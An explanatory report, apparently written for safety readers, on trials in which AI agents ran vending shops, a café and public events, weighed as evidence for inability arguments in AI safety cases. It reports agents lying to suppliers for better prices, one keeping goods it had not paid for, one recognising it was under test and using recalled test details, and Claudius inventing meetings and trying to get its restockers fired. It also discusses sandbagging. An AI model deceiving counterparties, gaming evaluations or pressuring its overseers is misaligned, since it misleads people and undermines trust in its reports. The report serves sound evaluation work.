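# Early results from AI agents managing businesses and coordinating volunteers

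## What was tried, and what a claim of inability has to show

In 2025 and 2026, several groups put language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, in charge of small projects that could not run without human help, including shops, a café, a charity appeal and a public event. The models did some of the work passably and some of it badly. The failures matter for AI safety because a developer might argue that if models lead people poorly, they could not do serious harm through people either. Whether the trials support that argument depends on what happened in them and on what a claim of inability has to show.

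In one of the first trials, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, filled the fridge. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that the shop failed to make money.

In May 2025 a team of four models in the AI Village, a public experiment that the group AI Digest runs, set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The models emailed venues, made a sign-up form and found a volunteer to host. They had a lot of help from the organizers and from strangers in their chat room. On 18 June, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, 23 people turned up in a San Francisco park.

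### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces more text. To let it run a shop, developers connect it to tools, such as email, a web browser and a file for notes, and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out, the result comes back as new text, and the model writes its next command. A model running in such a loop is called an *agent*, and the loop lets it act over hours or weeks.

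The *scaffold* is everything developers build around the model to make it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory, and any procedures the agent has to follow. In the office shop, it included a standing instruction to Claude that it owned a vending machine, should make a profit, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It also included a note-taking tool, because the shop's full history would have exceeded the amount of text the model can process at once. Without the notes, the same model would have had no record of last week's balance.

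A poor result can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the scaffold fails to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show its full ability, through better prompts, better tools, further training or repeated attempts. Anthropic attributed many of the shop's mistakes to missing scaffolding. A score from a trial with little elicitation shows only that the model can do at least that well.

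### Safety cases and inability arguments

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to aviation, railways and offshore engineering. The standard definition ties the argument to a given application in a given operating environment. Engineers maintain the safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

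Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, worked out what such an argument could look like for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe. They sorted the possible arguments into four kinds, which they illustrated with reasons to be confident that a diamond is safe from a robber: he is an infant (inability), he is in jail (control), he does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

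An *inability argument* is the part of a safety case in which a developer claims that a model could not cause a given harm even if it tried. The claim has to hold in every realistic setting, including one where nobody monitors the model and it has plenty of computing power. In the method Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team, meaning people who play the attacker's part, lists the strategies by which a model or its users could cause the harm. For each strategy, the team designs a *proxy task*, a safe task so basic to the strategy that a model which fails the task could not carry out the strategy. The developers then *fine-tune* the model, training it further on examples of people doing the task, and check that it still fails. They also have to show that this training reliably brings out hidden ability, that the model will not acquire the ability later while in use, and that the red team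 is about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

One of their examples resembles the trials. The harm is that AI systems acquire destructive power on their own. The strategy is to survive and copy themselves on the internet, at a profit, until they have accumulated large financial resources. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The reasoning is that a model that cannot set up an account will not accumulate those resources.

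In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to hacking. Their template starts from a *risk model*, which names an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, an AI system lets a person without technical expertise match a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. They advise developers to evaluate at least the easiest risk models, since a system that cannot help with the crudest attack is unlikely to help much with a harder one. The proxy tasks are hacking puzzles, and evaluators base the pass mark on how non-experts and apprentices score on the same puzzles with only an internet search to help them. These scores provide a *human baseline*, the measured performance of people on the same task under comparable conditions.

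The template also lists "defeaters", or ways the argument may fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly at, or put too little work into elicitation. A model may also *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below its ability, though Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 very unlikely to be capable of this. These worries arise because, as Clymer and colleagues point out, developers can easily show that a model has an ability by letting it perform the tasks, but to show that it lacks one, they have to rule out the reasons why the ability might have stayed hidden.

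Goemans and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers largely used inability arguments, stated or unstated, to vouch for their systems. A common form is the capability threshold, where a company tests a model for a dangerous ability and takes stricter measures if the model has it. If the model stays below the threshold, its release rests partly on a claim of inability. In 2023, for example, Anthropic adopted a standard under which it would take specific measures to secure its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the models could survive and copy themselves on the internet. Its 2025 account of the office shop mentions another such assessment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, of how well its models can do AI research.

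*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that this will not last, because improving models will eventually cross the thresholds. Clymer and colleagues likewise rated tests of dangerous capabilities high for practicality and strength but low for how well they scale to more powerful systems. Their examples concern bioweapons, self-copying and the theft of model weights, and the template of Goemans and colleagues concerns hacking. A claim about leadership can use the same structure, but it needs its own risk models, proxy tasks and baselines.

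### Why leadership matters

*Leadership ability* here means the ability to recruit people, give them workable tasks, keep them committed and adjust the plan until the group reaches a shared goal. It matters for safety because people can supply what a model lacks. Just as a crime boss can recruit someone to pick a lock, a model that gets every laboratory question wrong might still find a chemist to help, or pay someone to do the physical work.

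The trials contain mild versions of this. When the agents in the AI Village needed to phone a library but could not speak, a visitor to their chat offered to make the call. Other visitors coached them through CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to block automated software. This complicates the Mechanical Turk example, since an agent that cannot open an account alone may manage it with a person's help. At a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco in 2026, the agent in charge advertised for staff because it needed people in the store, according to a company post quoted in Blooloop's *Andon Market*.

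Clymer and colleagues mention in passing that AI systems might collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic, writing about its shop, described a more immediate and mundane danger, which is that criminals and other hostile groups could use models as middle managers to earn money for their activities.

Testing a model's technical skill while it works alone is therefore not enough to show inability. An inability argument has to hold in every realistic setting, including those where people help the model, so the developer must show either that helpers would make no difference or that the model could not lead them. Depending on people does make an attacker easier to stop in some ways. Helpers can refuse, quit, gossip or call the police, and a leader who knows no chemistry may not notice a chemist's mistakes. But how much these obstacles protect anyone depends on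 how well the model leads, so the developer still has to assess its leadership ability.

### The claim in four premises

A developer who wanted to use the trials as evidence of safety would have to defend something like the following argument. It is reconstructed on the pattern of Clymer and Goemans, not quoted from a developer's safety case.

1. The harm requires directing people at or above some level of ability.
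2. The trials exercise the abilities that the harm requires.
3. The trials drew out close to the model's full ability.
4. Measured performance lies below the dangerous level by a clear margin.

If all four hold, the model cannot bring about the harm through people. That conclusion does not follow if any of them fails, even if the agents performed very badly.

The level in the first premise is the *danger threshold*, and it varies with the harm. Tricking one courier into delivering one parcel takes far less leadership than holding together forty people who know they are breaking the law. Following the advice of Goemans and colleagues, a developer should worry about the courier case first. The premise also means that the argument doesn't cover harm a model could do without helpers.

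The second premise is harder to support because the trials did not start from a harm and derive a task from it, as evaluators do in the cyber template. Anthropic chose a vending business as a preliminary test of how well AI can manage and acquire economic resources, and the agents in the AI Village picked their own goal. Anyone relying on the premise therefore has to argue after the fact that stocking a fridge or bringing people to a park draws on the abilities that a harmful project would need. Working conditions may also differ. Fortune (2026) reports that the staff of the San Francisco shop are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay. The agent could thus rely on a human company's credit, which an agent recruiting for a crime could not do.

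On the third premise, the office shop's second phase used newer models and a better scaffold. But Anthropic did not train a model specially for shopkeeping, according to its *Project Vend* (2025). Clymer and colleagues regard training on human demonstrations as the gold standard for an inability argument.

The fourth premise requires a comparison with human performance. *Vending-Bench* (2026) gives a human baseline of $844 over 67 days for the simulated vending business that Andon Labs built before the office shop. For the second version, Andon Labs estimated that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Both figures measure money rather than leadership. A more telling comparison would be with a *novice manager*, a person without management experience who gets the same task, tools and time as the agent. Any gap between agents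 and people also has to persist with newer models. In the second phase of the office shop, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, weeks with losses largely disappeared.

The gathering of 23 people in the park is an *existence proof*, a single observed case showing that something can happen, but not how often. It refutes the claim that agents with some human help cannot gather a crowd at all. A failed event would not have proved that claim, and would have supported it only to the extent that the second and third premises hold.

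### The trials side by side

After the office fridge, Andon Labs had agents run a shop and a café. In April 2026 it opened the San Francisco shop and gave an agent $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit (KTVU, *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*). Retail Owners Institute's *When an AI agent opens a new store* identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The café opened in Stockholm in the middle of the same month, and AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026) reports its early takings. The simulations also continued, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which models ran competing machines and could email each other. In the AI Village, newer models prepared another event, which AI Digest logged day by day.

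The trials used different measures of success and different models, so their results do not form a single series.

| Date | Task | Models | Role of people | Headline result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | Raise money for charity | AI Village agents | Donors | $2,000 raised | AI Digest |
| Spring 2025 | Run an office shop | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Andon Labs restocked; Anthropic staff were the customers | Lost money | Anthropic |
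| May–June 2025 | Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people | Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 | Organizers and chat visitors helped; a volunteer hosted | 23 people attended | AI Digest |
| 2025, second phase | Run office shops in three cities | Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Delivery, restocking and rescue from bad deals | Loss-making weeks largely gone | Anthropic |
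| From April 2026 | Run a shop in San Francisco | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Paid staff, whom the agent chose | Staff hired; mistakes in schedules and orders | KTVU |
| From April 2026 | Run a café in Stockholm | Gemini | Baristas made and served the coffee | Over $5,700 in sales by May; under $5,000 of the budget left | AP |
| Mid-2026 | Prepare a second public event | Several, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 | A volunteer gave instructions | Sign-ups passed 50 during the preparations | AI Digest |
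| Reported August 2026 | Run competing vending machines in a simulation | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | None inside the simulation | Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182 | Vending Times |

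## A simulated vending business with one human comparison

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published Vending-Bench, the simulation that preceded the office shop, in February 2025. They wanted to test whether a model could keep handling simple tasks sensibly for months of simulated time, such as ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. They also wanted to test whether a model can acquire money, since many scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous depend on that.

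### How a run works

The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and it pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It finds wholesalers with a search tool and orders stock from them by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies. The goods arrive in a storeroom some days later.

The main agent cannot do physical work, so a second agent, the *sub-agent*, simulates it. The main agent sends written instructions to fill the machine, and the sub-agent does so in the simulation and reports back. When the main agent has finished for the day, it uses a tool to advance the simulation to the next morning. The software then calculates what the customers bought and deducts the fee.

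A run can last up to 2,000 messages. In a run of that length, a model processes more than 20 million tokens, which are chunks of text, often a short word each. In the standard set-up the model has access to only the latest 30,000 tokens, so it has to keep notes on anything older that it will need. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored every run by *net worth*, the agent's cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

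### How the software decides what customers buy

The customers are a formula. Each product has a base level of daily sales, a reference price that customers regard as normal, and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price goes up by one per cent. The software adjusts the base sales for the price and then multiplies the result by factors for the day, the weather and the variety of products in the machine:

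sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × relative price difference) × day × weather × variety

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a can of cola has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −2. If the agent charges $2.20, which is 10% above the reference price, sales fall by 20%, to 8 cans. The Saturday factor (1.25) raises sales to 10, rain (0.8) lowers them to 8, and a good range of products (1.25) raises them to 10 again. If the agent paid $1.00 a can, it makes $12 that day before the $2 fee. If it had charged $3.00, which is 50% above the reference price, the formula would have cut sales by 100%, and it would have sold nothing regardless of the day or weather.

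The agent sees only how much it sold, so it has to try several prices and track the results to find a good one. It also has to compare weeks to detect that some days are better than others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected this pattern in some runs.

### Five runs for each model and one for a person

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,217.93 on average, and OpenAI's o3-mini with $906.86. A person who played the same simulation finished with $844.05, ahead of the other seven models.

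Each model's results varied widely around its average, and every model had at least one run that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one very good run and four that failed within days, before it had sold anything. GPT-4o mini made money in two of its five runs. It sold more items than the person did, but too cheaply to earn as much.

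The human result comes from a single run, in which a person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours through a chat interface. The person haggled with suppliers, bought many different products to see which ones sold, and searched for past sales figures. They used the scratchpad, one of the note-taking tools, to record details such as suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. They did not discover that sales improved on particular days.

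In those five hours the person got through 67 simulated days, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. The extra days do not explain the model's lead, because it also gained more per day, about $17 compared with about $5 for the person.

Backlund and Petersson expected people to vary much less than the models, but they could not measure this with one human run. They based this mainly on the player's estimate that bankruptcy would be very unlikely however many times the player repeated the simulation. The estimate is plausible, because few people would abandon a business over a late delivery, as some of the agents did. But it is one person's opinion of their own future performance, given after a run that had gone well.

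Even in early 2025, these results did not help an inability argument, because the best model earned more than the only person measured. Its bad runs offer little reassurance, since anyone misusing a model could restart it after a breakdown.

### From a late delivery to a letter to the FBI

Most of the breakdowns began when an agent mistakenly believed that an order had arrived. Suppliers' confirmation emails gave an expected arrival date, and agents often assumed that morning that the goods had come, although deliveries could arrive later in the day. They told the sub-agent to fill the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because the goods were not in the storeroom. To recover, the agent only had to wait or check again later.

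In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed the business. It sent closure notices and treated 15 February 2025 as the official end. The simulation kept charging $2 a day, which the agent took for theft. The agent sent an "emergency" email about unauthorized fees, then reported a cyber financial crime to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center.

Whenever the agent sent a message that contained no action, the scaffold replied with the same line telling it to continue its mission. The agent refused, writing that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It later wrote that the universe had declared the business "metaphysically impossible", and the last message of the run is blank.

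The agent said that $24 had been stolen, which equals twelve days' fees, and that $476 was still at risk. The $476 is also the final net worth of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run. Almost all of the starting money remained, and the agent could have resumed trading at any time.

Other models reacted differently to similar problems. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, before its order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, from 30 days down to one second, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50. OpenAI's o3-mini began writing its commands as ordinary text, which the software could not carry out, and continued for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up because it thought it was almost out of money when it still had about half.

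Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, then sent hundreds of messages without doing anything useful. These included pleas for something to do and a story about its own despair. While writing the story, it reread an old email and inferred from its date that the goods had arrived after it last tried to stock them. It then had the sub-agent fill the machine and made some sales.

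These failures show that the models of early 2025 could not be left alone with a small business. They are weaker evidence of the limits of what the models could do. Many of the failures might have been prevented by a warning in the instructions that deliveries may come late in the day, or by a colleague who could tell the agent to check again the next day.

### Whether the agents ran out of memory

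Perhaps the agents lost track because they had too much text to deal with. Backlund and Petersson tested this by running GPT-4o mini with memories of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with more memory did worse, and those with less did not make up for it by taking more notes.

They also compared the day on which each model's memory filled up with the day on which it stopped selling.

| Model | Days until sales stopped (average) | Days until memory was full (average) |
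|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 50 | 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the only cause of the breakdowns.

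The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation does little to support it, because the low value depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Across the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.81. Even that would not show that full memory causes failure. Both columns count simulated days, so an agent that writes few messages per day will tend both to fill its memory late and to stop selling late. Individual cases are better evidence for the conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went on selling for 51 days after its memory was full, and Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full.

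Results also depended on the business conditions. With $100 at the start instead of $500, GPT-4o mini sold far fewer items, because it had less time to place a successful order before the daily fee used up its money. With a fee of $5 a day, every run ended before day 100. Removing the fee did not increase sales, and the agent tended to get stuck waiting for the next day.

### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs released a second version of the simulation in November 2025 and has since retired the first. The agent still starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, but it now runs the business for a full year unless it leaves the fee unpaid for more than ten days in a row. Andon Labs says it based the changes on its experience with real vending machines. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, for example by offering one thing and delivering another, and the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries can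 be late, suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and its instructions explicitly state that it will be judged only on its bank balance at the end of the year.

A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, and the best-performing models work at a steady rate throughout. They also get low prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers. An agent that stopped trading after a few weeks, as some did in early 2025, would end this test with almost nothing.

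Scores have risen quickly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a September post, reports an average balance of $35 for Grok 4.3 and $10,537 for Grok 4.7, a later model from the same company. In November, *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported a new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

| Model | Average balance after one simulated year | Reported by |
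|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 新智元 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Andon Labs |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Andon Labs |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 新智元 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Andon Labs |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | Andon Labs |

Epoch AI publishes Vending-Bench 2 scores, but it takes them from Andon Labs' leaderboard, so they are not an independent check. Some press coverage has confused two versions of the test. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) attributes Claude Opus 5's $11,182 to a year of competition with other machines, but Andon Labs' leaderboard lists that figure as the average for a machine run alone.

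Newer models do not always score higher. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, made less than Claude Opus 5. Some leaderboard scores are also close. Claude Opus 5 had $11,182 ± $2,094 and the older Claude Opus 4.7 had $10,937 ± $1,181, so more runs could easily reverse their order.

Claude Fable 5.2, which came twelfth, recognized that it was in a test and recalled from the original paper that every product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and treated customers' complaints as exam questions. 新智元 points out that these suspicions were partly right, because Andon Labs' description of the test mentions suppliers that cheat or close and customers who want refunds.

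The agent also traded cautiously, placing orders too small for wholesale prices and haggling weakly, and it paid about 40% more for the same goods. Andon Labs thought this caution explained only part of the low score. Still, an agent that suspects every supplier of trickery may behave differently in a real business, so its score is a doubtful measure of what it could earn there. Knowing the demand model could also have helped it, though evidently not enough to bring it near the top.

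### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon Labs calculated that a "good" strategy in Vending-Bench 2 could make $206 a day for 302 days, or $62,212, and rounded this up to $63,000. Secondary accounts often present this estimate as the human level, but no person played the game to produce it.

The estimate also far exceeds what a beginner has earned: at $206 a day, the imagined player makes about forty times as much as the person who played the first version. The two versions differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but it shows that earning $63,000 would take very good play. Gemini 4 Carbon earned about a quarter of that amount, so better models could earn much more in the simulation. The gap is weak evidence of how the model compares with an ordinary person.

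The only human score for either version is still the $844.05 from 2025. The best models now gain about $44 a day in the harder version, while the person gained $5 a day in the easier one. The same model looks far ahead of people or far behind them, depending on which of the two numbers someone chooses as the human level.

### Two simulated online shops

*MerchantBench* (2026) compares AI agents with several people. In this simulation, an agent runs an online shop for a year, using 26 tools and data from 98,843 real products. It has to find suppliers, list and price goods, and keep enough cash in hand. Some consequences of its decisions arrive late, as refunds, bad reviews and penalties, so it has to revisit decisions it made weeks earlier.

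The researchers tested eight models in two scaffolds, for 48 runs in total. The best combination of model and scaffold ended with 27.3% of the human participants' average final assets.

This is the strongest evidence among the simulations that people still do better. It fits poorly with the first Vending-Bench, where one model beat the only person who played, but the shops differ in difficulty and the players may differ in skill. How far the gap applies to novice managers depends on who the participants were and how much time and help they had.

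Some of the failures in *MerchantBench* resemble those of early 2025. Agents gradually stopped acting, or paid attention to less and less of the business. Some ignored feedback that arrived late. Others wrote a wrong assumption into their notes and became more committed to it each time they read it. A larger or better-organized memory would not prevent that last failure and could make it worse.

*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes another year-long online shop, which 18 models each ran five times. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending with about fourteen times its starting money, but ranked sixteenth at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5, which averaged more than $7,500 on Vending-Bench 2, went bankrupt twice, as early as day 17, before it had received any money from its sales.

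The large differences between runs did not disappear with the models of early 2025. Good results in one simulation also do not always carry over to another. A model that manages a vending machine for a year can run out of cash within three weeks when customers' payments take longer to arrive.

### Bargaining with software

A year of Vending-Bench 2 costs about $104 in model fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra. Nobody has to rent a shop or pay wages, and every run starts from the same conditions. Researchers can therefore repeat the same year several times to see how much the results vary, which is hardly possible with a real shop. They can also change only one condition, such as the daily fee.

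Andon Labs can read the agents' reasoning and compare it with what they write to suppliers. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. By this standard, Claude Opus 5.5 lied repeatedly. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda and had asked its supplier for a price of $1.00, but the supplier refused. It then told another supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price.

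GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, and it kept goods it hadn't paid for. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied according to Andon Labs, earned more than either of them. So lying can get an agent a better price, but it isn't necessary for a high score.

Bargaining is the part of the simulation that comes closest to influencing people. The invented soda price shows that a model can think of a useful lie and use it at the right moment, but the agent only had to convince software, so it doesn't show whether the lie would work on a person. A real wholesaler may know what competitors charge, ask to see an invoice, or stop dealing with a customer who has lied before.

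The customers are software too, and the agent cannot win their loyalty or persuade them. In the first version, a sub-agent carried out the main agent's instructions. In the second, the main agent uses a tool to move the stock directly. Neither version includes anyone whom the agent has to recruit, or who might misunderstand an instruction, lose interest or quit. The scores therefore measure how well a model keeps a business going when work gets done on command, but not how well it leads people.

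## A real shop run by Claude in an office

Soon after publishing Vending-Bench, Andon Labs proposed running the same business with real customers, and Anthropic offered space in its San Francisco office. Backlund and Petersson reused most of the simulation's code and built a first version in about three days, as they recall in *Reality*, a 2026 Latent Space interview. Anthropic called the trial Project Vend and nicknamed the agent Claudius.

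### The fridge and the people behind it

The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius could search the web, keep notes and change the prices at the checkout. It talked to customers on Slack, a workplace chat program, where they could ask for products or report problems. Its instructions allowed it to stock more than the usual office snacks.

The agent also had an email tool, which could not send real emails and instead passed its messages to Andon Labs, whose staff restocked and inspected the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, though nobody told the agent this. The agent's money was a figure in Andon Labs' database, and people reviewed its larger purchases. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 podcast interview, Backlund explained that they usually let the agent buy what it wanted but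 would not pay, for example, $6,000 for a metal cube.

The customers were Anthropic employees, who immediately tried to make the agent misbehave. Most of the activity came from them asking for odd things on Slack, though Backlund and Petersson had expected the agent to study which snacks sold and adjust the selection.

Petersson thinks the simulation is a better guide to how an ordinary vending machine would do than a machine at an AI company is. Backlund is less sure, because he expects people to try to trick any agent they can chat with. Customers' tricks probably made the shop's results worse than they would have been elsewhere, but the people who checked the shop's purchases could stop some of its worst decisions.

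### Good at finding suppliers, bad at setting prices

When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch chocolate milk, Claudius quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. When a customer proposed taking pre-orders for unusual items, Claudius announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do so. Anthropic reports that Claudius refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances. *What Is Claude?*, a New Yorker article by Lewis-Kraus, mentions requests for meth, broadswords and flails.

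The agent was much worse with money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that had the same drink for free, and it kept that price after a customer pointed this out. For a time it told customers to send payments through the app Venmo to an account it had made up.

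The shop's steepest loss began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Many colleagues then wanted metal cubes too. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost, bought a lot of them and sold them for less than it had paid. According to Lewis-Kraus, these sales cut the shop's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

Customers also talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and some got items for free, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off. When an employee asked whether this made sense, given that 99% of its customers worked at Anthropic, Claudius called it an excellent point. It then announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

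Budgeting was another weakness. The Cognitive Revolution describes an agent running one of the real machines that tried to buy five items at about $500 each with about $1,600 in its account. When the purchase failed, the agent bought three, which left about $100 for everything else.

In several of these cases, the agent had the fact it needed, or a customer supplied it, but the agent had trouble acting on it and then sticking to the decision when people asked for exceptions. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to say yes. That would handicap it in leading people as well as in selling to them, because a leader has to refuse some requests from people whose goodwill the project needs.

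### An agent that claimed to be a person

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service.

Backlund had been answering the agent's formal messages with very short ones, and the agent complained of unprofessional language. It claimed to have phoned Andon Labs' main office about this. According to Lewis-Kraus, Backlund replied that it had hallucinated the call and that the company had no main office. During the night, the agent also claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

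On the morning of 1 April, the agent told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything. The agent then tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff.

According to Petersson, someone asked whether this was an April Fools' joke. Claudius's notes then recorded a meeting with Anthropic security that never happened. In the notes, security told Claudius that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fools' joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation, apologized and went back to normal.

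Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. It notes that parts of the set-up were misleading, since the agent believed it was using email when its messages were going through Slack. Petersson noticed that the agent first claimed to be human in the argument with Backlund, then did so in the customer chats it was handling at the same time. He guesses that the notes of the invented meeting somehow cancelled the effect of the earlier text, but nobody has tested this.

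Backlund says Claudius tried a couple of times during the episode to have Andon Labs fired, although only Andon Labs could fill the shop's fridge. Andon Labs stayed because it was running the experiment. Volunteers or ordinary contractors might have left after the first strange complaint, leaving the shop with nothing to sell.

### New tools, a boss and a colleague

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase of the project. The business, which Claudius named Vendings and Stuff, now had a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It still could not pay for anything without a person's involvement.

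In the first version, one agent had to switch between perhaps ten simultaneous Slack conversations. Andon Labs replaced it with several parallel copies that handled separate conversations and shared some memory. Anthropic describes the other changes and what happened after some of them.

| Change | Purpose | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Keep track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries | Not given separately |
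| Purchase costs always visible | Avoid selling below cost | Not given separately |
| Web browser and deeper search | Compare suppliers' prices and delivery times | "Helped a lot" |
| Payment links | Collect money before ordering | Not given separately |
| Compulsory checks | Look up price and delivery time before answering a request | Higher prices and longer quoted waits, but more realistic ones |
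| CEO agent | Set targets and approve financial decisions | Fewer discounts, more refunds |
| Merchandise agent | Design and order clothing and other custom items | Many items made a decent profit |

The CEO agent, called Seymour Cash, had instructions to put profit first. It gave Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in the agents' shared Slack channel. In one message, Cash forbade margins below 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision.

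After Cash took over, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. A full refund costs the shop as much revenue as four 25% discounts on items of the same price, so the change may not have saved any money. Cash also refused more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently, but approved about eight times as many.

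Backlund told Latent Space how this happened. Claudius would tell Cash that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After more discussion, the two usually agreed. Petersson suspects that when two agents talk to each other for hours, their own messages crowd out other information, and both fall back on the helpful manner they learned in training. On some nights they exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Anthropic curbed this with firmer prompts.

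Anthropic thinks the shop may have started to make money in spite of its CEO, Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. The merchandise agent, Clothius, was more useful, in part because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to sell food and drink. The compulsory checks were among the most effective changes. Unlike Cash's targets, they made Claudius do some research before promising a customer anything.

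### What one changing shop can establish

Loss-making weeks became rare as the second phase went on, but it is hard to say why. Anthropic kept changing the models, prompts and tools, and it says there is no clean break between the two phases. Nobody ran the old version alongside the new one.

Employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, which could account for some of the fall in discounts. Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine, so it no longer had to pay others to put logos on tungsten cubes, which made the cubes much easier to sell at a profit. Separating the effects of better models and better tools would take a controlled comparison.

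The trial shows that an agent with these tools and helpers can keep several small shops open for months, without losing money in most of the later weeks. A field trial can also reveal failures that nobody would have thought to put in a simulation, such as the invented meeting with security. But it can't show how often such failures would happen in other shops, or how the agent compares with a human manager without a person running a similar shop under the same conditions.

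For an inability argument, the speed of the improvement matters more than its cause. Anthropic published the first shop's losses in June 2025. If a developer had cited them as evidence that its models could not run a business, the argument would have been out of date by December, whether the models or the tools had improved. Even then, Anthropic reports, the agents needed a great deal of human support, both for physical work and for getting out of bad deals with customers.

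### A security guard, an election and an onion contract

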